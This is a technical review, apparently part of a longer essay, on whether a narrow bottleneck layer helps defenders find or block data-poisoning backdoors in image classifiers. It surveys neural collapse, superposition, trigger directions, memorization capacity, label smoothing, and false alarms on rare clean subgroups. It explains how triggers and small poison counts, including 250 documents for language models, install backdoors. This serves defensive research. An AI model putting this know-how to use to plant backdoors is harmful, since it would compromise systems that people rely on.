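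The theorem for five to eight units assumes that all activation and weight vectors have length 1, and it considers a limit in which only the worst-classified examples count. It also treats each example's activations as free variables, so the label is the only property of an example that enters the model. A poisoned airplane labelled "bird" is therefore equivalent to a real bird in the model, and the two must merge. Whether they merge in a real network depends on the images and the layers below.

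Experiments on clean data suggest that real networks move in this direction at small widths. In *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023), a network with a two-unit feature layer learned to place the ten handwritten digits at roughly equal intervals around a circle. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar collapse in practical networks with many more classes than feature dimensions.

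The experiment most similar to the proposed layer appears in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021). The experiment reduced the last hidden layer to ten units in a ResNet-18 trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Examples with the same label still collapsed, and both networks were about as accurate as their wide versions. A narrow classifier can therefore remain useful, but this collapse would make poisoned examples harder to detect.

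Another experiment in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label. Large enough networks memorized these labels, and the features of images with the same label collapsed together even though the images had nothing else in common. A wrong label therefore doesn't prevent an image from merging with others that share that label. The collapse was stronger in wider networks, but this experiment varied the width of whole networks rather than one layer.

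Poison can also disturb the collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) compared clean and backdoored ResNet-18 networks using a measure of the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. On German traffic signs, the measure rose from 0.16 without poison to 1.35 with 5 percent of the training set poisoned and 5.06 with 20 percent. But even 5 percent is nearly 2,000 images, about twice the size of an average class, and all of them went into one target class. Gu and colleagues saw no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The measure averages over all classes, so it might miss a small separate group in one of them.

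### Differences that survive the collapse

Even when a class seems to have collapsed, its activations may still differ depending on what the images show. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The usual measures indicated that the activations had collapsed into five groups, but within each group they formed two clusters that matched the original classes.

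To test how much of the distinction between the original classes remained, they split each group in two without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten clusters. The classifier reached over 93 percent accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Separate clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs of training.

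This is strong evidence against complete merging. The case resembles the poisoned bird class, where airplanes and birds also share a label. The remaining differences are small compared with the distance between classes, but that needn't matter to a defender who compares images within a class. Merging hides the poison only if the gap between the poisoned and clean averages shrinks faster than the variation within each group. In the two-unit example, the averages are 4.5 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. If training shrinks both numbers a hundredfold, the groups are still nine standard deviations apart.

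This result may not apply to the proposal, for two reasons. First, the merged classes were the same size, while the 250 airplanes make up less than 5 percent of their class. Second, the layer had 512 units, and with five labels, at least 508 directions did not affect the centered scores. The original classes could have remained distinguishable along those directions without increasing the loss. In a layer of nine units or fewer, any remaining difference must affect the probabilities, and the loss depends directly on those. Yang and colleagues also found that the original classes emerged earlier in training than the collapse into five groups, which is another reason for a defender to record activations early.

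### Directions shared with other features

A narrow layer might instead keep the trigger but represent it in a direction that overlaps with others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this possibility in small networks that compress a list of numbers x into m hidden units and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of x represents a feature, which is a property of the input such as a floppy ear. Most features are absent from most inputs. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden units.

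Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much like PCA. With the ReLU, the network can store more features than it has units, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. For example, one unit can store two features if the first pushes its activation up and the second pushes it down. The ReLU recovers whichever feature is present, and this fails only when both are present and cancel out.

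"Toy Models of Superposition" reports that a network may not learn a feature, may store it in superposition, or may give it a dimension of its own. Rare features are easier to store in superposition because they seldom occur together, and important features are more likely to get their own dimension. In one experiment, a network with two hidden units stored five equally common features as the corners of a pentagon. When one feature became rarer, the others spread into some of its space, and below a certain frequency the network no longer represented it.

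A trigger that appears in 0.5 percent of the images is rare, so a narrow layer is more likely to omit it or make it share dimensions with other features. But the trigger is also important, because the network cannot fit the poisoned labels without it. The toy models do not show whether rarity or importance would have the stronger effect in a classifier.

Superposition would make a narrow layer harder to inspect. Examining one unit at a time would fail if each unit responded to several features. Measuring activity along the trigger's direction would work better, but clean images would also score on it if their features overlapped with that direction. The Welch bound limits how close to orthogonal a set of directions can be. Among 100 directions in 16 dimensions, at least two must have a cosine of 0.23 or more in absolute value, whereas 512 dimensions can hold 100 directions with no overlap.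 The 100 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many features a CIFAR-10 network needs at that depth.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, give a more encouraging result for very narrow layers. They trained the same kind of network on a limited number of examples, each with up to 10,000 features, most of them absent. With two hidden units and few training examples, the network memorized each example and spaced them evenly around a circle. With many examples, it learned five general features and largely ignored the rest.

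In a follow-up to that work, Adam Jermyn repeated some training examples, in one test including the same example five times among 30,000. The network learned a direction for that example alongside four general features, displacing the fifth. If a two-unit layer can learn a direction for an example that makes up less than 0.02 percent of the data, a 16-unit layer might learn one for a trigger that appears in 0.5 percent of it.

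However, the poisoned images share only a trigger, while Jermyn's copies were identical. Both toy models also reconstruct their inputs, so their loss rises directly when they fail to store an example. A classifier can fit a poisoned image while storing only that it is classed as a bird. The results for one to thirty hidden units therefore show that small layers can store rare examples, but not that training a classifier would cause them to.

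### A separate direction for the trigger

The best evidence that a backdoor can have its own direction comes from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, took pairs of images with and without a trigger and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. This gives a vector r. They then removed that direction from the weights that write to the network's main stream of activations:

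W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Across 33 backdoored networks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent. The remaining success came mostly from one attack, which overlays a faint picture on CIFAR-100 images. For every other attack, the rate fell below 5 percent. The reverse test also worked: adding r to the activations of clean images sent 93.7 percent of them to the target class.

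One direction was therefore nearly sufficient to control the backdoor, and ordinary classification hardly depended on it. But these networks have 768 activations for each patch, so losing one direction has little effect. In a 16-unit layer, one direction would be a sixteenth of the space. The method also requires matched pairs, which a defender can't construct without knowing the trigger. Like premise 1, r reflects the difference between an airplane with and without the trigger, not between a triggered airplane and a bird.

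Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, tested a similar idea in convolutional networks. They estimated the average shift from 100 pairs of images and subtracted it from the activations of triggered images at five depths. If the network then recognized the original object, the trigger must have caused much the same shift in every image. The table shows accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images in a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18:

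| Attack | Clean images | Triggered images, best depth | Triggered images, after last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 91.8% | 91.7% | 78.6% |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 93.6% | 93.0% | 50.6% |
| WaNet (warped image) | 91.2% | 89.7% | 60.0% |
| IAD (different trigger for each image) | 91.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

In 18 of 21 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the correction worked best when applied before the last block, and the three exceptions all used the IAD attack. After that block, a single shift no longer describes the trigger's full effect for most attacks, which is a problem for a bottleneck layer placed there. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that later layers have discarded some of the original content. If so, no correction could restore it. Detection might still work, because a poisoned airplane image that has lost its airplane features may still differ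 from a clean bird image.

In both studies, the evidence for separate directions comes from layers with hundreds or thousands of activations. The evidence for collapse in layers of two to ten units comes from clean data. Nobody appears to have varied the width of one layer while keeping the poison the same, so the effect of width on the different outcomes is unknown. Whether the network would still learn the backdoor with such a narrow layer is a separate question.

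### Training the network to keep the groups apart

The defender controls training and could change the loss so that it favors separation. One option is label smoothing, which replaces the one-hot label with a mixture:

y_smooth = (1 − α)y + α/C

With ten classes and a smoothing rate α of 0.1, the target probability is 91 percent for the labelled class, instead of 100 percent, and 1 percent for each of the others.

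Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *LS2*, show that smoothing is equivalent to adding one term to the ordinary loss. For an example with label y and activations h, the term is

(α/C) Σ_c (w_y − w_c) · h

where w_c is the row of output weights for class c. Its gradient with respect to h is the same for every example with that label. Ordinary smoothing therefore pushes the poisoned airplanes and the clean birds in the same direction by the same amount, so this term alone does not separate them.

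The LS2 method gives each example its own smoothing rate. For the first ten epochs on CIFAR-10, it uses a rate of 0.1 for every example and records each example's margin, the score of the labelled class minus the highest other score. It then continues training with rates between 0 and 0.2, giving higher rates to examples with larger average margins. If poisoned and clean examples have different margins early on, they get different rates and their activations move apart.

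Peng and colleagues tested this on a PreActResNet-18 with 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, 0.3 percent of the whole set. The attack, Adap-Blend, makes poisoned examples difficult to separate from clean ones. The share of poison that each detector removed was:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Smoothing at 0.1 | LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.7% | 33.3% | 72.7% |
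| SPECTRE | 2.6% | 66.7% | 82.0% |

When the model was retrained without the examples that SPECTRE flagged, the attack success rate was 71.2 percent with ordinary training, 13.7 percent with ordinary smoothing and 2.4 percent with LS2. Separation therefore depends on the loss as well as on the attack and the architecture. The large benefit of ordinary smoothing is surprising because it pushes poisoned and clean examples equally. It may help by also making each class more compact, which could leave poisoned examples that do not fit in farther from the clean ones.

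These networks had ordinary widths, but LS2 might also help in a narrow layer because it changes the target outputs. At a rate of 0.1, the target gap between the output for the labelled class and the output for each other class is log(0.91/0.01) = 4.5. At a rate of 0.2, it is 3.7. Two examples with different outputs must have different activations, even in a layer of nine units or fewer.

LS2 works only if poisoned and clean examples have different margins early in training. In the six attacks with changed labels that Peng and colleagues tested, poisoned examples generally had smaller margins than clean ones at the tenth epoch. They had larger margins in SIG, a clean-label attack. In LC, the other clean-label attack, the margins were about the same, so LS2 has little basis for telling poisoned examples from clean ones.

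## Whether a narrow layer keeps a backdoor from being learned

A narrow layer might keep the network from learning the backdoor by leaving no room for it. The discussion so far has assumed that the network does learn the backdoor and that the defender then has to find the poison. This claim is separate from the one in the proposal and conflicts with it, because a defender who inspects the layer needs some trace of the trigger to pass through it.

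If the bottleneck layer passes on no information about the grey pixel, a triggered airplane has the same activations as it would without the pixel, so the network classifies it as an airplane and the backdoor fails. The 250 poisoned images would have the label "bird" but the activations of airplanes, and the defender could probably find them as ordinary labelling mistakes. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images are real birds, so the defender would find nothing unusual about them, but the backdoor would still fail. The dangerous case is a layer that passes on enough information about the pixel for the network to classify triggered airplanes as birds, but too little for the defender to tell the poisoned images from other birds.

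### Memorization capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) work out when a backdoor is possible. They consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a learner that picks a classifier from a fixed set H to minimize errors on the training data. The true classifier is h*. A patch is a change to an input that leaves its true label the same, such as adding a grey pixel.

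The learner can memorize k sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k on top of h* if, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, H contains a classifier ĥ such that

ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for clean inputs x

The sets must be nonempty and must not overlap. The memorization capacity is the largest k for which this is possible. It is the number of groups of unusual inputs the learner could label arbitrarily without making more mistakes on clean data.

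For a backdoor, the relevant sets come from applying an allowed patch to all the inputs outside the target class. Some patch gives the attacker a working backdoor if the capacity for such sets is at least 1, and no attack of this kind can succeed if it is 0. With a capacity of k, the attacker can install k different backdoors at once.

The number of poisoned examples needed is on the order of

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

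Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the acceptable probability that the whole attack fails. VC(H), the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The formula does not include the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can be tiny.

Experiments on language models fit this pattern. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Being about twenty times smaller than the largest model did not protect the smallest one, but even it probably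 had plenty of spare capacity.

### Finding room in a linear classifier

A small example shows where the capacity comes from. Three numbers describe each image. The first, x₁, is between −3 and −1 for airplanes and between 1 and 3 for birds. The second, x₂, is between −1 and 1 for both, and the third, x₃, is always 0 in clean images. The true classifier is the sign of x₁, with +1 meaning "bird".

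The attacker's trigger sets x₃ to 0.5. Consider the classifier

ĥ(x) = sign(x₁ + 12x₃)

The classifier is correct on all clean images, because x₃ is 0. For a triggered airplane, the sum is at least −3 + 6 = 3, so the answer is "bird". Replacing 12 with −12 gives the answer "airplane" instead. The learner can therefore give triggered airplanes either label, and the capacity is at least 1. Manoj and Blum show that if clean data occupy s of d dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s.

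A narrow layer might delete x₃, which would leave no spare dimension, but the attacker could set x₂ to 10. The classifier sign(x₁ + 0.9x₂) is still correct on all clean images, and a triggered airplane scores at least −3 + 9 = 6. The attack works because the gap between the classes lets the learner tilt the decision boundary. If clean images also filled the gap, right up to x₁ = 0, any tilt would misclassify some of them and the capacity would be zero. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear classifiers through the origin when the clean data fill a convex region except for the decision boundary.

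The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't determine whether a backdoor can be learned, because a direction in which clean data vary little can also hold one. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues proved that for linear models with squared loss, a trigger of fixed strength is most effective along the direction of least variance. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5 percent of the training set poisoned, was also most vulnerable along low-variance directions. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites an earlier proof of a similar result for normally distributed data.

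Training a bottleneck layer favors whatever directions lower the loss, and the grey pixel lowers the loss on 250 images. If a defender instead used PCA to reduce the images to their most variable directions before training, many such triggers would disappear.

### The layers below the bottleneck

The classifier's inputs are fixed in the linear example, but in a network the layers below the bottleneck also learn, so they can convert the trigger into the answer "bird" before the bottleneck.

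As shown earlier, a linear bottleneck of nine or more units just before the output layer doesn't restrict what a CIFAR-10 network can compute, so a network with this bottleneck can still have any backdoor that the wide network could have.

Going below nine units may not help much either. To classify birds, the network needs some pattern of bottleneck activations that leads to the answer "bird". If the lower layers can recognize the pixel, they can produce the same pattern for a triggered airplane. The backdoor then needs capacity only in those lower layers, which the defender hasn't narrowed, and no unit of its own in the bottleneck. This is also the merged case, in which inspection fails.

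A bottleneck earlier in the network could be more restrictive. If the layers below it are too simple to recognize birds, the trigger has to pass through as a separate feature, sharing the bottleneck's limited capacity with features such as wings and beaks. But the features needed for ordinary classification would also have to fit, so accuracy on clean data would probably fall.

Detecting a trigger can take very little capacity. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyze a single unit with a squared term:

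f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

If u is perpendicular to the trigger, training sets β to zero and the model is linear. If training can turn u toward the trigger, the squared term becomes a trigger detector. Let π be the poisoned share of the original class and α the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate. When π is small, α grows as π^(−1/2) for the linear model but only as π^(−1/4) for the unit that learns its direction. An attacker who uses a hundredth as much poison needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about three times as strong against the unit that learns its direction. Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case.

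The derivation sets u to the ideal direction. In tests with gradient descent, the learned direction reached 60 to 95 percent of the maximum overlap with the trigger. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learned features could also be backdoored with weaker triggers than networks with frozen features. Seddik and Seddik did not vary layer width, but their result makes it hard to argue that 16 units are too few to detect a grey pixel.

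### Filtering poison and learning robustly

Manoj and Blum also asked whether a learner could resist backdoors without identifying the poisoned examples. They define the robust loss of a classifier h on a dataset S as

L(h, S) = average over (x, y) in S of max_p 1[h(p(x)) ≠ y]

where p ranges over the allowed patches, including the one that changes nothing. An example counts as an error if any allowed patch makes h misclassify it.

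They compare backdoor filtering with robust generalization. In backdoor filtering, the defender removes enough poison that minimizing the robust loss on the remaining data gives a classifier with low robust loss on new data. In robust generalization, the defender must produce such a classifier but can use any method. With enough clean data, a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other. A filtering solution can be turned into a robust generalization solution when up to a third of the training set is poisoned. The reverse works up to a sixth, and requires a learning method that tolerates twice the actual share of poison.

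The theorems assume two classes and a learner that knows which patches the attacker may use. Manoj and Blum note that the theorems do not automatically extend to deep networks, because the theory behind the proofs does not explain how such networks generalize. Robustness to every allowed patch is also a much stronger requirement than failing to learn one particular trigger. So even if a narrow layer blocked the grey-pixel trigger, the theorems would not show that it detects poisoned data in general.

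Another of their results suggests limiting the size of the weights instead of the number of units. Suppose a linear classifier must score every example at least 1 on the correct side, using a weight vector no longer than 1/γ. A trigger must then have a length of at least 2γ to move an input's score from −1 to +1. If the trigger is shorter and enough poisoned examples carry it, the learner cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned data, and the remaining training loss is a sign that something is wrong.

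### Experiments with simpler and smaller models

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested limits of this kind. They trained linear classifiers and support vector machines on pairs of classes, such as airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, with 1,500 training images per pair. For CIFAR-10, the classifiers used features from a pretrained network, AlexNet. The training objective was

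loss on clean data + β × loss on poisoned data + λ × size of the weights

A larger λ gives a simpler classifier. As β rises from 0 to 1, the poison gradually gains its full weight. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against β. If the curve falls steeply at first, the classifier learns the backdoor easily.

At some settings, classifiers were accurate on clean images but mostly ignored the trigger. Fewer settings produced this result when the trigger was larger or more visible. Cinà and colleagues recommend regularizing as much as possible and accepting a small loss of accuracy.

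Many of the seven training images with the most influence on a test prediction contained the trigger in complex classifiers, but not in simple ones. Preventing the backdoor can thus also remove the unusual influence that a detector might look for.

They then fine-tuned two pretrained networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes:

| Poisoned share of whole set | Epochs | ResNet-18: attack success / clean accuracy | ResNet-50: attack success / clean accuracy |
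|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% / 95.9% | 72.0% / 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% / 97.4% | 80.7% / 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% / 95.7% | 94.4% / 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% / 97.2% | 95.1% / 98.9% |

At a 5 percent poisoning rate, the smaller network was much harder to backdoor and only one or two points less accurate. Most of the protection disappeared when the attacker tripled the amount of poisoned data. The two networks differ in both depth and width, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

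Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing width in *Attack of the Tails*. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, to classify tweets as positive or negative. The attacker labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The word embeddings and the hidden state always had the same size, either 25, 50, 100 or 200. The backdoor was easy to insert at 100 or more and harder at smaller sizes, where ordinary accuracy also fell. A VGG-9 image network was also harder to backdoor when its convolutional layers were half as wide.

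Even 25 dimensions are far more than two classes require at the output, so the smaller LSTMs probably resisted the backdoor because the whole model had less capacity, not because they had too few dimensions to represent the answer "negative". The setting also differs from the proposal because Wang and colleagues used federated learning and a backdoor that responded to rare but natural inputs instead of an added trigger.

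Comparisons between architectures are harder to interpret. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four pretrained networks on three image datasets, poisoning between 0.5 and 2 percent of each training set. VGG-19, which has the most neurons, was usually the easiest to backdoor, and AlexNet was the hardest. AlexNet was also the least accurate, at 85 percent on clean CIFAR-10 compared with 93 to 97 percent for the others.

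Abad and colleagues suspect that networks with more capacity are more vulnerable to backdoors, but they do not think capacity fully explains AlexNet's resistance. AlexNet and VGG-19 both end in three fully connected layers, with 4,096 units in the wide ones, so the width of those layers cannot explain the difference in resistance. A possible cause is the placement of dropout, which switches off random units during training. The attack success rate was nearly zero when only AlexNet's last layer was trained, but the backdoor began to work when the other fully connected layers were trained too. AlexNet's resistance also depended on the trigger's size. On MNIST, enlarging the trigger from 6 to 8 percent of the image's width and height raised the attack success rate from about 10 percent to as much as 80 percent.

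### Layers that filter out the trigger

A defender can also insert a layer to remove the trigger. The neural polarizer does this in a network that already has a backdoor. It consists of a linear convolution followed by normalization, and its output has the same shape as its input, so it doesn't narrow the network. For a layer with 512 channels, for example, it would have 512 filters. The defender freezes every other layer and trains the polarizer on a small set of clean images.

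Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, training alternates between two steps. The first creates a substitute for the trigger by finding a small change to each clean image that pushes the network toward a likely wrong class. The second adjusts the polarizer so that the network classifies both the changed and the original images correctly.

This works less well if the guess about the target class is wrong. The 2025 version, *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, uses the backdoored network's prediction as the guess, because a successful attack makes the network predict the target class. Its simplest form trains a separate polarizer for each class and uses that prediction to choose between them.

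A polarizer learns to discard trigger features because its loss penalizes their effect. Training a bottleneck layer on poisoned data instead encourages it to keep those features, since they help it fit the poisoned labels. A perfect polarizer would also remove the evidence needed to detect poisoned data, so a defender who wanted both to remove trigger features and to detect poisoned data would have to inspect the activations before the polarizer.

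### A width that fits the task but not the trigger

For narrowness alone to prevent a backdoor, the defender would need a width k that satisfies

k_task ≤ k < k_trigger

where k_task is the smallest width that gives acceptable clean accuracy and k_trigger is the smallest at which the backdoor also works. Just before the output layer, k_task may be small. The ten-unit ResNet-50 described earlier was about as accurate as its wide version. But if the lower layers are flexible enough to turn the trigger into ordinary "bird" activations, k_trigger is equally small and no suitable width exists. A late bottleneck is cheap in accuracy for much the same reason that it is weak as a barrier: the lower layers can do most of the work.

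Training might still fail to produce the backdoor at some widths where it could exist. Any such widths would depend on the trigger and the amount of poison, both of which the attacker chooses. The defender can estimate k_task from ordinary test accuracy, but measuring k_trigger requires triggered images. The defender could plant a known trigger in a copy of the training set and measure its success rate at several widths. The result would apply only to similar triggers. If a grey pixel failed at k = 6, a faint overlay on the whole image might still succeed.

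## Anomalies that are not poison

The defender deletes the training examples that stand out in the bottleneck layer, which makes sense only if most of them are poisoned. But clean data also contain small, unusual groups, and an anomaly score is the same whether a group is unusual because of an attack or because of ordinary variation.

### Small groups in clean data

One label often covers several kinds of image. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines chest X-rays labeled "pneumothorax", a collapsed lung. Most of them show a chest drain, the usual treatment, but the network's training labels did not record drains. K-means on the network's final features still found one cluster in which 84 percent of the images showed a drain and another in which only 17 percent did. The untreated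 cases were more dangerous but made up only about a fifth of the test images with this label, and a defender who deleted the smaller cluster could lose many of them. Such groups do not always separate, and k-means found no meaningful split in a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays.

Irrelevant objects can also split a class. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones. Some of the benign photographs contain a brightly colored patch, and their activations form a separate group. A detector could easily misidentify that patch as the trigger of a clean-label backdoor.

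Sohoni and colleagues also explain why the subgroups a network classifies least accurately are often easy to separate. If the network has a higher error rate on one subgroup of a class than on another, a larger share of that subgroup must lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the two subgroups must have different activations.

Labelling errors are a third source of anomalies. An airplane image that an annotator accidentally labelled "bird" may keep some of its airplane activations, just as a poisoned one may. These false alarms are harmless because the defender is better off without the mislabelled images.

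Clustering also produces false alarms, because k-means splits even a clean class in two. Chen and colleagues report the split for ten clean classes, in which the smaller cluster held 40 percent of the examples on average. A defender who always deleted the smaller cluster would lose that much clean data.

Spectral signatures have a similar problem, because images of a rare kind of bird add as much variance to their class as the same number of poisoned images at the same distance from the rest of the class.

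A very narrow layer might make it harder to tell poisoned images from legitimate ones. With nine units or fewer before the output layer, an image usually stands out only if its class probabilities are unusual. Many difficult but legitimate photographs have unusual probabilities, while poisoned images that the classifier has fitted well can have ordinary ones.

### Counting the false alarms

With an assumed limit of 250 poisoned images, the spectral removal rule deletes 375 images from each CIFAR-10 class, or 3,750 in all. Even if it catches all 250, 93 percent of the deleted images are clean. If the data contain no poison, every deleted image is clean.

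A defender who correctly identified the target class would delete only 125 clean images along with the 250 poisoned ones.

Setting a threshold instead of a quota does not avoid the problem, because poison is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of the poison and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean images. It would flag about 238 poisoned images and 2,500 clean ones, so only 9 percent of the flagged images would be poison. For half of them to be poison, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.5 percent.

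These deletions may barely affect overall accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Tran and colleagues, removal and retraining changed accuracy on ordinary test images by no more than one percentage point. But suppose that 100 of the 5,000 training images of trucks show fire engines, and that these have the highest scores in the class. The rule deletes all 100 fire engines and fewer than 6 percent of the other trucks. If fire engines are equally common in the test set, they make up 20 of its 10,000 images. Misclassifying all 20 would lower overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which the defender would probably not notice.

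### Who bears the cost

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on two datasets with known rare groups. Waterbirds photographed on land make up 1.2 percent of the first, which contains landbirds and waterbirds. Blond men make up 0.9 percent of the second, which contains faces labelled "blond" or "not blond". They tested EPIc, a defense that repeatedly drops training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. EPIc generally removed the rarest group at about the same rate as the poison, and the common groups much more slowly.

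On the faces, accuracy for the group the classifier did worst on was 40.5 percent with EPIc and 54.8 percent when the researchers prevented EPIc from removing the rare group. Overall accuracy was 94 percent in both cases. On the birds, the corresponding losses for the worst group were 3 to 7 points, no larger than the variation between runs.

EPIc works on gradients, but they also tested GEORGE, a method from Sohoni and colleagues that works on activations. GEORGE clusters the last hidden layer's activations within each class, much as activation clustering does. It then gives small clusters more weight in training so that the network learns rare groups better, whereas a poison detector would remove those clusters. When the bird data contained poison, the smallest cluster held 98.5 percent of the poison, 93.4 percent of the waterbirds on land and 12.5 percent of the common groups. Deleting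 that cluster would remove nearly all of the waterbirds on land, the rare group. Choosing the number of clusters automatically, by silhouette score, did not separate the rare birds from the poison either.

The same confusion makes it risky to protect rare groups. Just Train Twice, another method for helping them, repeats the training examples that a first network misclassifies. On the faces, a backdoor succeeded 97.7 percent of the time when the repeated examples included the poison and 0.3 percent when they excluded it.

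*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) proposes a detector that tracks each example's loss during training. The paper acknowledges that classes with little data may have unstable losses, which may make the detector more likely to flag their examples.

A set of verified clean images could help, but only if it includes the rare groups. If a group makes up 2 percent of a class, five randomly chosen images, the number TED++ used, will include none from that group 90 percent of the time. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest choosing a balanced reference set, but note that it may be hard to collect enough labelled examples of rare groups.

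### Whether a backdoor differs from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that these mistakes are more than a weakness of particular detectors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A trigger is a pattern that changes a network's predictions when someone adds it to test images, while predictions on ordinary images stay the same.
2. Patterns that occur naturally in clean data can have this effect.
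3. An attacker can plant a pattern that looks natural.
4. Statistical methods for finding contaminated examples rely on knowing what clean data look like, and nobody has an adequate mathematical description of natural images.
5. Without some assumption about the data or the attack, a defender therefore cannot tell a backdoor from a natural feature.

They support the second premise with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where adding a tennis ball to an image can make a network classify it as a tennis ball. They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made networks more likely to classify them as deer. To support the third premise, they pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other test images then pushed the predictions toward "cat".

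An honest photographer might have collected the same pictures of cats in hats that an attacker would use to poison the dataset. A detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

This rules out a detector that works for every dataset and attack, but some backdoors can still be easy to find. Data collection without an attacker would almost never produce 250 airplanes labelled "bird" with a grey pixel in the same place. The defender does have to state an assumption, which for the narrow layer would be that no clean group differs from its class as much as the poison does. The X-ray and waterbird examples suggest that this is often false.

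### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues replace the assumption that poison has unusual activations with the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the average margin (the labelled class's lead over the next-highest score) on images with the feature when the network trains on exactly k other images that have it. The strength of the feature is

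s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the benefit of one more training image with that feature. A working backdoor needs a large total benefit. Without poisoned training images, the network rarely gives triggered images the attacker's label, and with all p of them it usually does. The margin must therefore rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small ResNets per experiment, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, usually half. For every training image z, they then fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin on z from which images were in the training subset. The formula gives each training image a weight, which measures how much its presence helps z. For a group G of images that share a feature,

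strength ≈ average over z in G of (mean weight of images in G − mean weight of images outside G)

The strongest feature therefore belongs to the group whose members help each other most, compared with how much other images help them. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, for the right group size, this group is exactly the set of poisoned images if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin and the datamodels are accurate enough. Finding the best group exactly takes too long, so they start from random groups and swap images in and out as long as the total improves. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, score each image by how often it ends up in the chosen groups, and usually delete the highest-scoring 10 percent.

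The tests covered eight attacks, four with changed labels and four clean-label. For four of these attacks, the table gives the share of triggered test images that the retrained network classified correctly. The self-paced method is an earlier defense that assumes poison does not help the network classify clean data.

| Attack | No defense | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Self-paced method | Strongest feature |
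|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, 1.5% of training set | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Changed labels, 5% of training set | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, images also distorted | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Only the strongest-feature method worked in all eight tests, though the self-paced method did slightly better in six. The strongest-feature method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. When 1.5 percent of the training set was poisoned, at least 85 percent of the images it deleted were clean.

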